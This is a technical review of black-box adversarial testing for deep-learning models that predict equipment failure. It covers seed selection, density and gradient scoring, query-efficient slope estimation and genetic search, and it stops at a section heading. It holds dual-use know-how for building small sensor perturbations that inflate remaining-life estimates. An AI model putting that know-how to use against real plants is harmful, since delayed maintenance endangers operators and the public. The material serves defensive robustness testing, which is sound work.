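# Black-box adversarial testing of deep-learning models that predict industrial equipment failure

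## Prognostic models and how small input changes mislead them

Prognostics and health management (PHM) uses a machine's sensor data to detect faults, diagnose them and predict failure, so that the operator can plan maintenance instead of waiting for a breakdown. It is used in nuclear power plants, aircraft, oil and gas installations, mines and medical equipment (Goebel, 2024, *Cybersecurity in Prognostics and Health Management*). Deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, now make many of these predictions. They most often predict remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before the machine no longer does its job.

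A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can cause a large error in these models' output. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers and later, as *INTARG* (2026) recounts, in time-series models. An input with such a change is called an adversarial example, and adversarial testing is the search for these inputs before the errors cause harm. In black-box testing, the tester submits inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or internal calculations.

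### From sensor to maintenance order

*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) describes the usual route for sensor readings, such as temperatures from the compressor of an aircraft engine. The sensor sends each reading over a network, often a wireless one, to a computer near the machine (the "edge"), which cleans the data and runs a trained model on them. The edge computer also sends the data to a cloud service, which retrains the model and sends back the new version. A display shows the prediction to an engineer, who decides whether to order maintenance. The machine, sensors, network and software together form an industrial cyber-physical system.

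*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes software agents, built on large language models, that can replace the engineer at the end of that chain. The agents take in the sensor data and the RUL estimate, look up the relevant procedure and issue the work order. The paper reports that such agents have moved from demonstrations into common production use. A wrong estimate can then lead to a wrong or missing work order before any person has looked at it.

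Sensor readings can be corrupted by accident at every stage. The sensor can drift out of calibration, electrical noise can distort the signal, or the network can drop a value that the edge software then replaces with an estimate. An intruder can attack at the same stages. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the entry points into a physical layer of sensors and actuators and a network layer of data packets. In their example, an intruder slightly alters the recorded flow for a tank of sulphuric acid, which could keep a monitoring model from raising the alarm while the tank overflows. Mode and Hoque cite a 2019 alert in which a US government security team warned that someone with physical access to certain aircraft could attach a device to the CAN bus, the shared data line between instruments, to record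 readings and inject false ones.

Stuxnet, the malware that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin too fast, also showed engineers there normal readings on their screens, as Goebel recounts. Those false readings deceived people, and no learned model was involved. Evidence that altered readings can also mislead a prognostic network comes mainly from experiments on stored data.

### Windows, estimates and the cost of being late

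A single reading is a poor indicator of wear, so the model's input is a window of the most recent readings, arranged as time steps by variables. *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) uses windows of 30 cycles by 14 sensors for the simpler turbofan records, or 420 numbers per input, where a cycle is one flight. The engines in those records have 21 sensors, but seven give constant readings. Researchers usually drop those seven and rescale the others, commonly to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A change of 0.03 on that scale is 0.03 standard deviations, whether the sensor measures temperature or shaft speed. The window moves forward one cycle at a time, so consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles.

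Predicting RUL is a regression task, in which the model f takes a window x and returns a number. Researchers calculate the true RUL for each training window by counting back from the cycle at which the engine failed. Most cap this value at 125 cycles, because a healthy engine shows almost no sign of wear and a model cannot distinguish 180 remaining cycles from 250. Below the cap, the true value falls by one with each cycle. Fault diagnosis is usually a classification task. The model computes a score for each possible condition, such as "healthy" or "inner-ring fault", and returns the label with the highest score.

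Overestimating an engine's remaining life is more dangerous than underestimating it. An underestimate takes a sound engine out of service and wastes parts, labour and flying time, while an overestimate delays maintenance and can lead to a failure in the air. The usual turbofan score therefore penalises overestimates more heavily. In the version given in *CruiseBench* (2026), an error of d cycles adds exp(d/13) − 1 to the total if it is an underestimate and exp(d/10) − 1 if it is an overestimate. An underestimate of 40 cycles adds about 21 points, and an overestimate of 40 cycles adds about 54.

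Fuel-cell researchers weight the difference between early and late forecasts more heavily. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing method called HERO. It scores models with a rule that halves a forecast's credit when the forecast is 20% too early or only 5% too late.

The cap at 125 cycles also limits how far a harmful input change can raise the estimate. A model trained only on values up to 125 will seldom predict a higher one, so the estimate for a healthy engine can rise only a little. The estimate for an engine near the end of its life can rise much further. Raising it from 15 cycles to 60 is the expensive kind of error, and it occurs when the estimate matters most.

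### The data behind the experiments

Machines that run until they fail are rare in industry, and their owners seldom publish the records. Much of the research therefore relies on a few public data sets.

C-MAPSS, the most popular source of engine data, is a NASA program that simulates a large turbofan. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) gave each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear, made its losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially, and added noise at several stages. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) list four subsets with published answers. The simplest, FD001, has one type of fault, one operating condition, 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. The hardest, FD004, has two types of fault and six operating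 conditions. More than half of the publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed used FD001, so much of what researchers know about these models comes from the easiest case.

Bearings are a standard subject for fault classification. They account for roughly half of all failures in rotating machinery, according to figures cited in *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026). The usual benchmark is Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*. Experimenters there used electrical discharges to cut pits 0.007 to 0.040 inches across into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of a motor bearing. They reinstalled the bearing and recorded its vibration under different loads at 12,000 or 48,000 samples a second, so a tenth of a second of recording holds at least 1,200 values.

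The third source is the IEEE PHM 2014 data challenge, which used two fuel-cell stacks of about 1 kW each. A fuel cell turns hydrogen and oxygen into electricity, and its voltage falls as it ages. Harel (2021) reports in *IEEE PHM Data Challenge 2014* that each stack ran for about 1,000 hours, the first under nearly constant conditions and the second with ripples in the current. *A Hybrid Prognostic Method for Proton-Exchange-Membrane Fuel Cell with Decomposition Forecasting Framework* gives the steady current as 70 amperes and the ripples as 10% triangular waves at 5,000 cycles a second. "Failure" is defined by convention here, and Hu and colleagues took the stack's life to end when its voltage had dropped by a set share, using five thresholds from 3.5% to 5.5%. Unlike the turbofan records, these data were measured on real hardware, but they come from only two stacks.

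### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is simple to define for a classifier, because a label either changes or does not. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz et al., 2019) defines it as an altered series that lies within a set distance of the original and receives a different label. In one of the paper's examples, a network correctly classified a spectrograph of coffee beans as Robusta, but classified it as the more expensive Arabica after a change too small to notice on the plot.

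An RUL model has no label to flip. Mode and Hoque carried the classifier's definition over and asked only that the new estimate differ from the old one. Read literally, that admits nearly everything, since almost any change to the input moves a real-valued output by some fraction of a cycle. Hu and colleagues add a threshold. With δ standing for the change to the window, their problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ ε_y, with x + δ a valid input.

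The tester looks for the smallest valid change to the input that moves the estimate by at least ε_y. A change is valid only if it respects the physical limits of the machine. Hu and colleagues write ε for this threshold and also for the largest permitted change to an input, which is confusing because the output tolerance ε_y is a number of cycles or hours, while the perturbation bound ε is a distance on the rescaled sensor axis. Many testers instead fix ε first. They allow every input value to move by at most ε, look for the change that shifts the estimate furthest, and check whether that shift reaches ε_y.

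The formula compares the model's new estimate with its old one and does not use the true value. Suppose an engine has 40 cycles left, the model's estimate is 55, and ε_y is 10. A change that lowers the estimate to 42 meets the condition, although it makes the prediction better. Now suppose the estimate starts at 48. A change that raises it to 54 fails the condition, although the error grows from 8 cycles to 14 and exceeds the tolerance. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in a second definition, local robustness, which is the probability that the model's error relative to the true value stays within tolerance for inputs near a given record. A test report is hard to interpret unless it makes clear which comparison the tester used.

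The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of a shift, so early and late shifts count equally. A tester concerned mainly with failures in service can drop the absolute value and require f(x + δ) − f(x) ≥ ε_y, which leaves only changes that lengthen the estimate.

### Why a chosen change does more than noise

Industrial data are noisy, but a model that copes with noise is not necessarily safe from small changes in general. The simplest possible RUL model illustrates why. It is a weighted sum of the 420 values in a window of 30 time steps and 14 sensors. In this example, every weight is either +1 or −1, and each value can change by 0.03.

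The worst change raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each of the 420 changes then pushes the estimate in the same direction by 0.03 cycles, for a total of 420 × 0.03 = 12.6 cycles. If the signs are random, as with noise, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the estimate moves by about 0.03 × √420, or 0.6 cycles. The worst change therefore moves the estimate about twenty times as far as typical noise does, although both make equally large changes to each sensor reading. Random noise could in principle produce the worst combination, but the odds are one in 2⁴²⁰. Even after many noise tests, an engineer could wrongly conclude that the model is stable to within a cycle or two.

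This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that deep networks, despite their complexity, behave almost linearly over short distances and so have the same problem. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation, though its title indicates a different one. The factor of twenty is also the attacker's best case, because it assumes that the weights are equal in size. If the model put all its weight on one reading, the chosen change and the random one would do the same harm. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases.

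In practice, the number of inputs seems to affect how easily a model can be fooled. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked classifiers on 85 public data sets and found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. The data set with the shortest series, only 24 readings each, was the second hardest. Their explanation is that an attacker has fewer small changes to add up when a series has fewer points. A vibration record with thousands of values gives the attacker far more changes to combine.

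In a real network, the gradient takes the place of fixed weights. It gives, for each input value, the rate at which the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit. Projected gradient descent works in the same way but usually starts from a random point inside the limit. The extra steps help because the gradient changes as the input changes. With ε set to 0.1, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cut accuracy by an average of 43% with the single-step method and 57% with the iterative method. Mode and Hoque also found the iterative method more damaging when they applied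 both to turbofan models.

An attack that follows the gradient of a remaining-useful-life (RUL) model's error pushes the estimate further to whichever side of the truth it already lies on. If the model initially predicts failure three cycles too early, the attack makes the prediction even earlier. To look specifically for late predictions, the tester has to follow the gradient of the estimate itself.

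### What the tester can see

All three methods need the gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term white-box for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and black-box for one with little or none, who may still be able to submit inputs and read the results. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as a network's design but not its parameters. Someone planning a test mainly needs to know what the model returns for each query, or submitted input.

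| Access | What comes back | How the search can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The slope of the error or the estimate for every input value | Follow the slope |
| Numerical outputs | An RUL estimate, or a score for each fault | Compare the outputs for slightly different inputs |
| Labels only | The name of a fault, or "alarm" and "no alarm" | Look for the point where the label switches |
| No queries | Nothing | Attack a substitute model and hope that the same inputs mislead the target |

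Remaining-useful-life (RUL) models tend to be more exposed than classifiers at the black-box levels because they normally output a number. If a small input change moves the prediction from 31.2 to 31.4, the tester can already see which direction of change raises it. A fault label stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, so the tester learns almost nothing from each query before then. Operators can remove most of this guidance by showing outsiders only a coarse category, such as "service within the month", instead of the number.

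The methods in the table serve two different activities. One is testing, in which the owner of a model looks for its failures in order to judge or repair it. The owner can often work on an offline copy, so that the test changes nothing on the plant floor, using stored records whose true outcomes are known and running as many queries as computing resources allow. An owner who also has the parameters has little reason to ignore them, since NIST says the main purpose of white-box analysis is to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

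Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they considered such attacks less feasible in real cyber-physical systems. Black-box attacks can also be difficult, because the prediction may appear only on a control-room screen that an intruder on the sensor network cannot see. A burst of strange queries may also attract attention.

Timing also makes a real attack harder. A tester can alter all 30 cycles of a stored window at once, but an intruder who cannot reach the stored history can alter only new readings and needs 30 flights to control every value in the window. Each false reading stays in the input for 30 successive windows, so a value that helps the attack now must not undermine it later.

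A plant that buys its prognostic model from a supplier may receive predictions through a web service and never see the model's parameters. Its engineers know their machines and hold years of sensor records, but they have no more access to the model than an outsider does. Without the supplier's help, they can only do black-box testing.

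## Choosing which sensor records to test

A search for adversarial examples starts from a real sensor record, called the test seed, and queries the model once for each of many slightly altered copies. In a timing experiment, Hu and colleagues ran HERO for 100 rounds with 300 altered copies per round, or about 30,000 queries per seed. Their fuel-cell data contain 10,134 time points, and a window used as a seed can end at almost any of them. Searching from every window would take about 300 million queries, so the tester has to choose which windows to use.

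Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* that most testing methods choose their seeds at random. They proposed starting instead from records that are both common in operation and likely to be fragile. They built their method, Hierarchical Distribution-Aware testing (HDA), for image classifiers, and HERO adapts it to industrial time series.

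Testing common records is meant to find failures that matter in practice. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argued that testers who ignore how software will be used are likely to spend their budget on failures that hardly ever arise in service. Fragility matters because even 30,000 queries will find nothing if the model's output barely changes anywhere near a record.

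### Local and global robustness

HDA expresses fragility through local robustness. Take a record and the region η around it, meaning all inputs within a small distance r of that record. The local robustness of a classifier in that region is

R_l(η, y) = ∫_{x∈η} I(x) p_l(x | x ∈ η) dx.

Here y is the correct label, and I(x) is 1 if the model assigns that label to the input x and 0 otherwise. The function p_l gives the relative likelihood of each input within the region. R_l is therefore the probability that the model correctly labels an input from the region.

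Global robustness combines the regions:

R_g = Σ_η p_g(x ∈ η) R_l(η, y).

The weight p_g(x ∈ η) is the probability that an input in operation falls in region η, so regions where inputs fall more often count for more. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined small cells of the input space in the same way to estimate how often a classifier would be wrong.

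HERO keeps both formulas and changes only I(x). For a model that predicts remaining useful life (RUL), I(x) is 1 if |f(x) − y| ≤ ε_y, where f(x) is the estimate, y the true value and ε_y the tolerance. If an engine has 40 cycles left and the tolerance is 10, any estimate from 30 to 50 counts as correct.

The size of the region is harder to adapt to remaining-life prediction. Huang and colleagues chose r from the gap between classes. In real image collections, pictures with different labels lie at least some minimum distance apart, so a small enough change cannot turn a true 7 into a true 1. Remaining life has no such gap, because it falls by one with every cycle and consecutive windows are nearly identical. Hu and colleagues instead use the machine's physical limits to bound the change, and they assume that the true remaining life stays the same inside the region.

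Because global robustness, R_g, is an average, it can be high even when local robustness is low in some regions. Suppose 95% of operation falls in regions with a local robustness of 0.99, and the other 5% falls in regions close to failure, with a local robustness of 0.60. R_g is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.97, although the model misses the tolerance for 40% of inputs near the end of a machine's life.

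Choosing seeds well is meant to save queries, but measuring local robustness itself takes queries. Huang and colleagues call this a paradox. They avoid it by predicting local robustness from an indicator that takes few queries, which they calculate at the record without searching the region around it.

### Estimating how common a record is

A turbofan window is a point in 420-dimensional space. Even thousands of windows are sparse in that space, so counting neighbours is of little use. HDA and HERO therefore compress each record first.

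HERO does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder turns the window into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the window from it. HERO's encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the time steps in order and updates a running state at each one. From the final state for window x_i, the encoder calculates a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each number in the code. During training, the decoder receives a random draw, z_i = μ_i + σ_i · u_i, where u_i is standard normal noise. The decoder therefore learns to rebuild the same window from slightly different codes, so similar windows end up with codes that are close together.

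Training minimises

Loss = MSE(x_i, x̂_i) + β · D_KL( N(μ_i, σ_i²) ‖ N(0, I) ).

MSE is the mean squared difference between the window x_i and its reconstruction x̂_i. N(μ_i, σ_i²) is the normal distribution that the encoder produced for this window, and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, with mean zero, variance one and uncorrelated dimensions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. For each dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1. The factor β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the MSE. If β is too large, every window's code collapses towards the centre and common windows look like rare ones. Huang and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight.

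Kernel density estimation then turns the codes into a density. It places a small bump on the mean code of each window and adds up the bumps:

k̂(z) = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} K_{h_i}(z − μ_i), with h_i = σ_i.

The value k̂(z) is the estimated density at the point z, and N is the number of windows. The kernel K sets the shape of the bump, usually a normal curve. The bandwidth h_i sets its width, which HERO takes from the encoder's standard deviation. Suppose the code has one dimension, three windows have mean codes of 0, 0.1 and 3, and every bandwidth is 0.5. The density is about 0.53 at 0, where two bumps overlap, and 0.27 at 3, where there is only one.

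With this choice of bandwidth, an isolated window with a very small σ_i can get a high density purely from its own bump, because narrower bumps are taller. Testers can avoid this by fitting the density to one set of records and scoring another. Huang and colleagues, for example, fitted the density to the training images and chose seeds from the test images.

### Scoring fragility and ranking the records

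HERO's indicator of fragility is the size of the gradient of the model's loss:

G = ‖∇_x Loss(f(x), y)‖_∞.

"Loss" here measures the RUL model's error, not the autoencoder's. The gradient ∇_x holds one derivative for each value in the window, and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among them. HERO rescales G and the density to a common range, multiplies them, and takes the k records with the highest products as seeds, where the budget determines k.

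| Record | Density | Fragility | Product | Order of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: very common, fairly stable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 2 |
| B: fairly common, fragile | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C: rare, most fragile | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 3 |

Record B is tested first, although it doesn't have the highest value on either measure. Hu and colleagues call the product of the two measures "approximated global robustness". The term is easy to misread, because a high value means the model is probably weak on that record.

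Which records are selected depends on how the tester rescales the scores. The usual min–max method sets the lowest value in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. The rarest record then gets a product of 0, however fragile it is, and a single very large gradient pushes all the other fragility scores close to 0.

Overlapping windows cause another problem, which is rare in image collections. Consecutive windows are likely to have almost equal densities and gradients, so if one ranks first, its neighbours probably rank close behind. The thinned fuel-cell record has one point every six minutes, so a budget of ten seeds could be spent on a single hour of operation. Ranking windows by the product of density and gradient does not prevent this, but requiring a minimum time gap between seeds would.

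The gradient score is also only a rough guide to fragility. It measures the largest single derivative, but when every reading can change by up to ε, the largest possible shift in the estimate combines the effects of all the readings. In the linear model with 420 weights of +1 or −1, the largest derivative is 1, and changing every reading by 0.03 can shift the estimate by 12.6 cycles. In a model that uses only one reading, with a weight of 2, the largest derivative is 2, but the same limit allows a shift of only 0.06 cycles. The sum of the derivatives' absolute values would rank these two cases correctly.

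The error already present at the record also distorts the score. If the loss is the squared error, as in HERO's later search, its gradient is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of the estimate. The score is therefore zero wherever the estimate is exactly right, even if a small change in the input would greatly change the estimate. Suppose the tolerance is 10 cycles. At one record the estimate is off by 1 cycle and changes by 5 cycles per unit of input, so the score is 10. At another it is off by 8 cycles and changes by 1 cycle per unit, so the score is 16. If the error grows in both cases, the first record reaches the tolerance after 1.8 units of change and the second after 2, so the record with the lower score fails sooner. Dividing the slope of the estimate by the remaining tolerance would rank them correctly.

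### Fragility scores without access to the gradient

Hu and colleagues present HERO as a black-box method that needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings. Its search does use only the model's outputs, but its fragility score is a gradient, and calculating that directly requires white-box access. They had no trouble getting this access in their own experiment, because four of HERO's six authors had also helped develop the fuel-cell model under test, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A temporal scale transformer framework for precise remaining useful life prediction*. A plant that receives its predictions through a supplier's web service could not calculate the score this way.

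Huang and colleagues are explicit about the difference. They label their gradient score white-box and offer a black-box alternative based on the separation of outputs:

S_sep(x) = min_{x̂} ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖_∞, over all records x̂ whose label differs from that of x.

For a classifier, f(x) is the list of scores that the model gives record x for the possible labels. S_sep is the smallest difference between that record's scores and those of any record with another label. Suppose a bearing model scores a healthy bearing at 0.55 for "healthy" and 0.45 for "inner-ring fault", and a damaged bearing at 0.45 and 0.55. S_sep for the healthy bearing's record is then at most 0.10, and the record probably lies close to the boundary between the labels. Calculating S_sep takes one query per record. Because a small separation means high fragility, the tester has to invert S_sep before multiplying it by the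 density.

This works for bearing-fault classifiers that return scores, but not for remaining-useful-life (RUL) models, which have no labels to separate. If every remaining life counted as a separate label, the nearest "different" record would usually be the next window, one cycle later, and an accurate model would give a score close to zero for every record. A tester could instead split the range at a maintenance threshold, say 30 cycles, and measure how close each estimate is to it. This finds records where a small error would change the maintenance decision, but it doesn't measure how steeply the estimate responds to its inputs.

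The tester can also estimate the slope from queries. In the finite-difference method, the tester changes one value by a small step, records how far the output moves, and divides by the step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, count one query per input value plus one for the unaltered input, or 268,204 queries for a well-known image classifier. Stepping both up and down is more accurate but takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for a single image according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Sensor windows are far smaller. A turbofan window of 420 values needs 421 queries with steps in one direction and 840 with steps in both.

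Measuring slopes for a whole pool of 10,000 windows, at 421 queries each, would take about 4.2 million queries, enough for 140 full searches of 30,000 queries. Ranking windows by density requires no queries, because the autoencoder works on stored data. Testers could rank by density first and measure slopes only for the 500 most common windows, which would take about 210,000 queries, enough for seven full searches.

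Random probes need even fewer queries. The tester moves every value in the window at once, up or down at random, by the same small step. In the two-sided version, described in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018), the tester queries f(x + hΔ) and f(x − hΔ), where x is the window, h is the step size and Δ is a random list of +1s and −1s. Dividing the difference by 2h estimates the slope in the direction Δ. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that one image attack used this method to go from two queries per input value to two in total at each step of the attack, without losing much accuracy.

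*You Only Query Once* (2021) points out that a single random direction gives a poor estimate of the whole gradient because the estimate has high variance. To choose seeds, though, the tester needs only the gradient's length. The square of the slope along a random Δ equals, on average, the sum of the squared derivatives. Averaging 50 such squares and taking the square root therefore estimates the gradient's length, typically to within about 10%, however many values the window holds. This takes 100 queries per record. HERO's formula uses the largest derivative instead, but the overall length is arguably a better measure because it takes every reading into account.

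A large step h biases the estimated slope by averaging over curves in the model's response, but rounding can hide the effect of a small step. If the service reports remaining life to the nearest tenth of a cycle, a step that changes the model's prediction by 0.01 cycles will usually leave the reported value unchanged.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Most of the evidence on how well density and fragility scores work comes from experiments on images. Huang and colleagues tested HDA on five image datasets, with ten trained models for each.

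They first checked the density estimate by drawing 1,000 random codes from it, decoding them into images and measuring the Fréchet inception distance between these and the training images. The distance is lower when two sets of images have similar features. For handwritten digits, it was 0.4 for codes drawn from the estimate and 13.7 for codes drawn uniformly from the whole space. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 0.3 and 12.1. The estimate clearly captures something about the data, although uniform sampling is an easy baseline to beat. The codes had only 4 to 32 dimensions, and they warn that kernel density estimates perform poorly in many dimensions.

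The compression was less convincing. Huang and colleagues grouped the codes into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the true labels, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.57 for digits but only 0.02 for photographs of house numbers, so the house-number codes hardly reflected the digit in the picture. Principal component analysis, an older linear method, did worse on both. A tester with sensor data could similarly check whether windows from the same stage of wear have similar codes.

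The same researchers tested whether the indicators track fragility by estimating the local robustness around each of 1,000 test images from each collection. In absolute value, the correlations with local robustness were 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient score and 0.56 to 0.79 for the separation score. Black-box testers of classifiers therefore lose little by not having the gradient. But a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so either score will misjudge many individual records.

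The most useful test of seed selection is whether it leads to more adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, HDA's search found an adversarial example from 21% of random seeds and 68% of selected ones. The success rate of a standard white-box attack rose from 42% to 79%. On CIFAR-10, both methods succeeded from every random seed, so selection could only make the adversarial examples more typical of the data. The selected seeds had about twelve times the density of random ones. Seed selection therefore helps most when the model is fairly robust and adversarial examples are hard to find.

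Hu and colleagues state that gradients correlate strongly with local robustness in HERO's fuel-cell model, but they don't report measuring the correlation. The model's owner could test this on an offline copy by starting searches from a few hundred windows with high and low gradient scores and comparing how often the model fails in each group.

Some evidence on selecting tests for regression models comes from predicting a car's steering angle from a camera image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this task in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, which compared 15 ways of selecting test inputs. Five rely on a classifier's confidence in its labels, so they do not apply to regression. Selecting images by neuron coverage, which favours inputs that activate many different neurons, found an average of 66 large errors, against about 38 for random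 selection, but this method needs white-box access.

Neuron coverage also gave the worst estimate of the steering models' overall accuracy, with an error of 20 percentage points compared with 1.6 for random selection. Similarly, a tester who picks HERO's seeds for their fragility cannot treat the share that fails as the model's failure rate in operation.

### Records close to failure

Density weighting is reliable only to the extent that the stored data match real operation. Hu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, assume that the training data are an unbiased sample of the real world, but they concede that a serious mismatch could undermine the validity of the tests. A mismatch is likely with fuel cells because the public data come from a laboratory bench. A stack in a vehicle would pass through conditions that are rare or absent in those records, and the density estimate would give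 those conditions little weight.

The same problem arises within the life of a single machine. An engine that runs for 200 cycles yields 171 windows of 30 cycles, and only 15 of them, about 9%, have fewer than 15 cycles left. Such windows are even rarer in service, because operators withdraw most engines before they fail. The late windows are probably also more scattered, which lowers their density further. Healthy engines resemble one another, so their codes are close together, while wear in the simulated turbofans accelerates towards the end and makes successive windows differ more.

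For a near-failure window with a rescaled density of 0.05 and the highest possible fragility, 1.0, the product is 0.05. A mid-life window with a density of 0.9 needs a fragility of only 0.06 to rank higher. Mid-life windows can therefore fill the whole budget before the ranking reaches a machine that is about to fail.

Late predictions do the most harm on these records, and the usual cap on remaining life leaves the estimate the most room to rise. Density weighting therefore tends to direct the search towards windows with the least room for a dangerous overestimate.

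Giving more weight to common conditions makes sense if the aim is to reduce the average number of errors in service, and a rare condition then deserves little of the testing budget. But that average counts every error equally, while maintenance engineers consider some errors worse than others. The turbofan score also treats errors differently, with a heavier penalty for overestimates of remaining life.

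Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment shows that an average error can hide larger errors on rare cases. Most steering angles are close to zero, because cars mostly drive straight. When the researchers built a test set with many more sharp turns, one model's typical error rose from 1.6% to 4.2% solely because the mix of cases had changed.

Testers can keep the density score and still select records near the end of life by dividing the records into bands of remaining life and ranking each band separately. With a budget of 60 seeds, 20 could come from windows with more than 80 cycles left, 20 from those with 30 to 80, and 20 from those with fewer than 30. Among windows near failure, density then favours those typical of that stage. Alternatively, testers can multiply the product by the cost of a late prediction at each record.

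Neither remedy gives the owner more data. *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025) notes that in practice records are scarce in the test set as well as the training set, which earlier studies had overlooked. In its experiments on simulated engines, thinning out only the training records improved predictions, possibly because this removed some noisy samples, while thinning out both sets made predictions worse. Scarcity also limits seed selection. The public fuel-cell data cover two stacks, so even a large share of near-failure seeds would represent only two ageing histories.

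## Searching for harmful changes using only the model's outputs

After choosing a seed, the tester searches all windows within ε of it for the one that gives the largest prediction error for the smallest change. Search methods for this optimisation problem differ mainly in how they use the model's previous outputs to choose the next query, and one method can need fifty or more times as many queries as another.

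### Scoring a candidate

A search needs one number that ranks any two altered windows. HERO builds it from two parts. The prediction loss L_pred is the sum of squared errors over the time steps that the model forecasts. The similarity loss L_sim is the mean squared difference between the altered window and the seed. HERO rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

L = α·Norm(L_pred) − (1 − α)·Norm(L_sim).

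The search maximises L, and the weight α sets how much a large error counts relative to a small change. With α = 0.7, a candidate with the largest error and the largest change scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. One with 0.8 on the error scale and 0.3 on the change scale scores 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 and ranks higher. With α = 0.3, the first candidate scores −0.40, while a window that barely differs from the seed and barely moves the prediction scores about 0, so the search would settle on harmless windows.

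Hu and colleagues also give an earlier version of the objective, which maximises the prediction error plus α times the distance from the seed. As printed, that would reward larger changes. The mistake probably comes from HDA, where Huang and colleagues write the same sum with a measure of image quality in place of the distance. They note that the measure needs a minus sign if it falls as the images become more alike. Anyone reimplementing HERO should use the later formula.

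If the tester rescales losses using the minimum and maximum of the current set of candidates, the scale changes as the search proceeds, and scores from different rounds are not comparable. For example, a loss of 50 scores 0.5 when losses range from 0 to 100, but 0.25 once another candidate reaches 200. A high L also does not show that the error exceeds the tolerance ε_y, so the tester has to check that separately.

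### HDA's genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. HDA starts with N copies of the seed and adds random noise of up to r, the radius of the search region, to every value. It then repeats four steps:

1. Score every candidate.
2. Draw parents at random, with better candidates more likely to be drawn.
3. Cross pairs of parents by swapping a random half of their values, which gives two children.
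4. Alter a few values in the children at random, staying inside the region, and put children and parents together as the next population.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the best score no longer rises.

Unlike an ordinary genetic algorithm, HDA uses two scores. For a classifier, Huang and colleagues define the prediction loss J as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one, so J is at least 0 when the model gets the label wrong. The algorithm chooses parents by J alone whenever most candidates have a negative J, and by J plus α times the image quality whenever most of them fool the model. Switching between the two scores prevents the failure in the α = 0.3 example, where rewarding small changes stops the search from ever finding a harmful one. HERO uses a single score, so it lacks this protection. For an RUL model, the obvious counterpart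 of J is |f(x̃) − y| − ε_y, where x̃ is the altered window, y is the true value and ε_y is the tolerance. It is positive when the error exceeds the tolerance.

The published algorithm sets each candidate's chance of becoming a parent to its score, J, divided by the sum of all scores. This formula fails when scores are negative, as most are at the start. For example, two candidates with scores of −0.2 and −0.6 get chances of 0.25 and 0.75, which favours the one further from fooling the model. HDA found adversarial examples in practice, so its code presumably shifts the scores first.

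Huang and colleagues considered NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems with two goals, which returns a range of compromises between them. They rejected it because it needs a huge number of queries, many of which would be used on images that look fine but do not fool the model.

### Artificial rabbits

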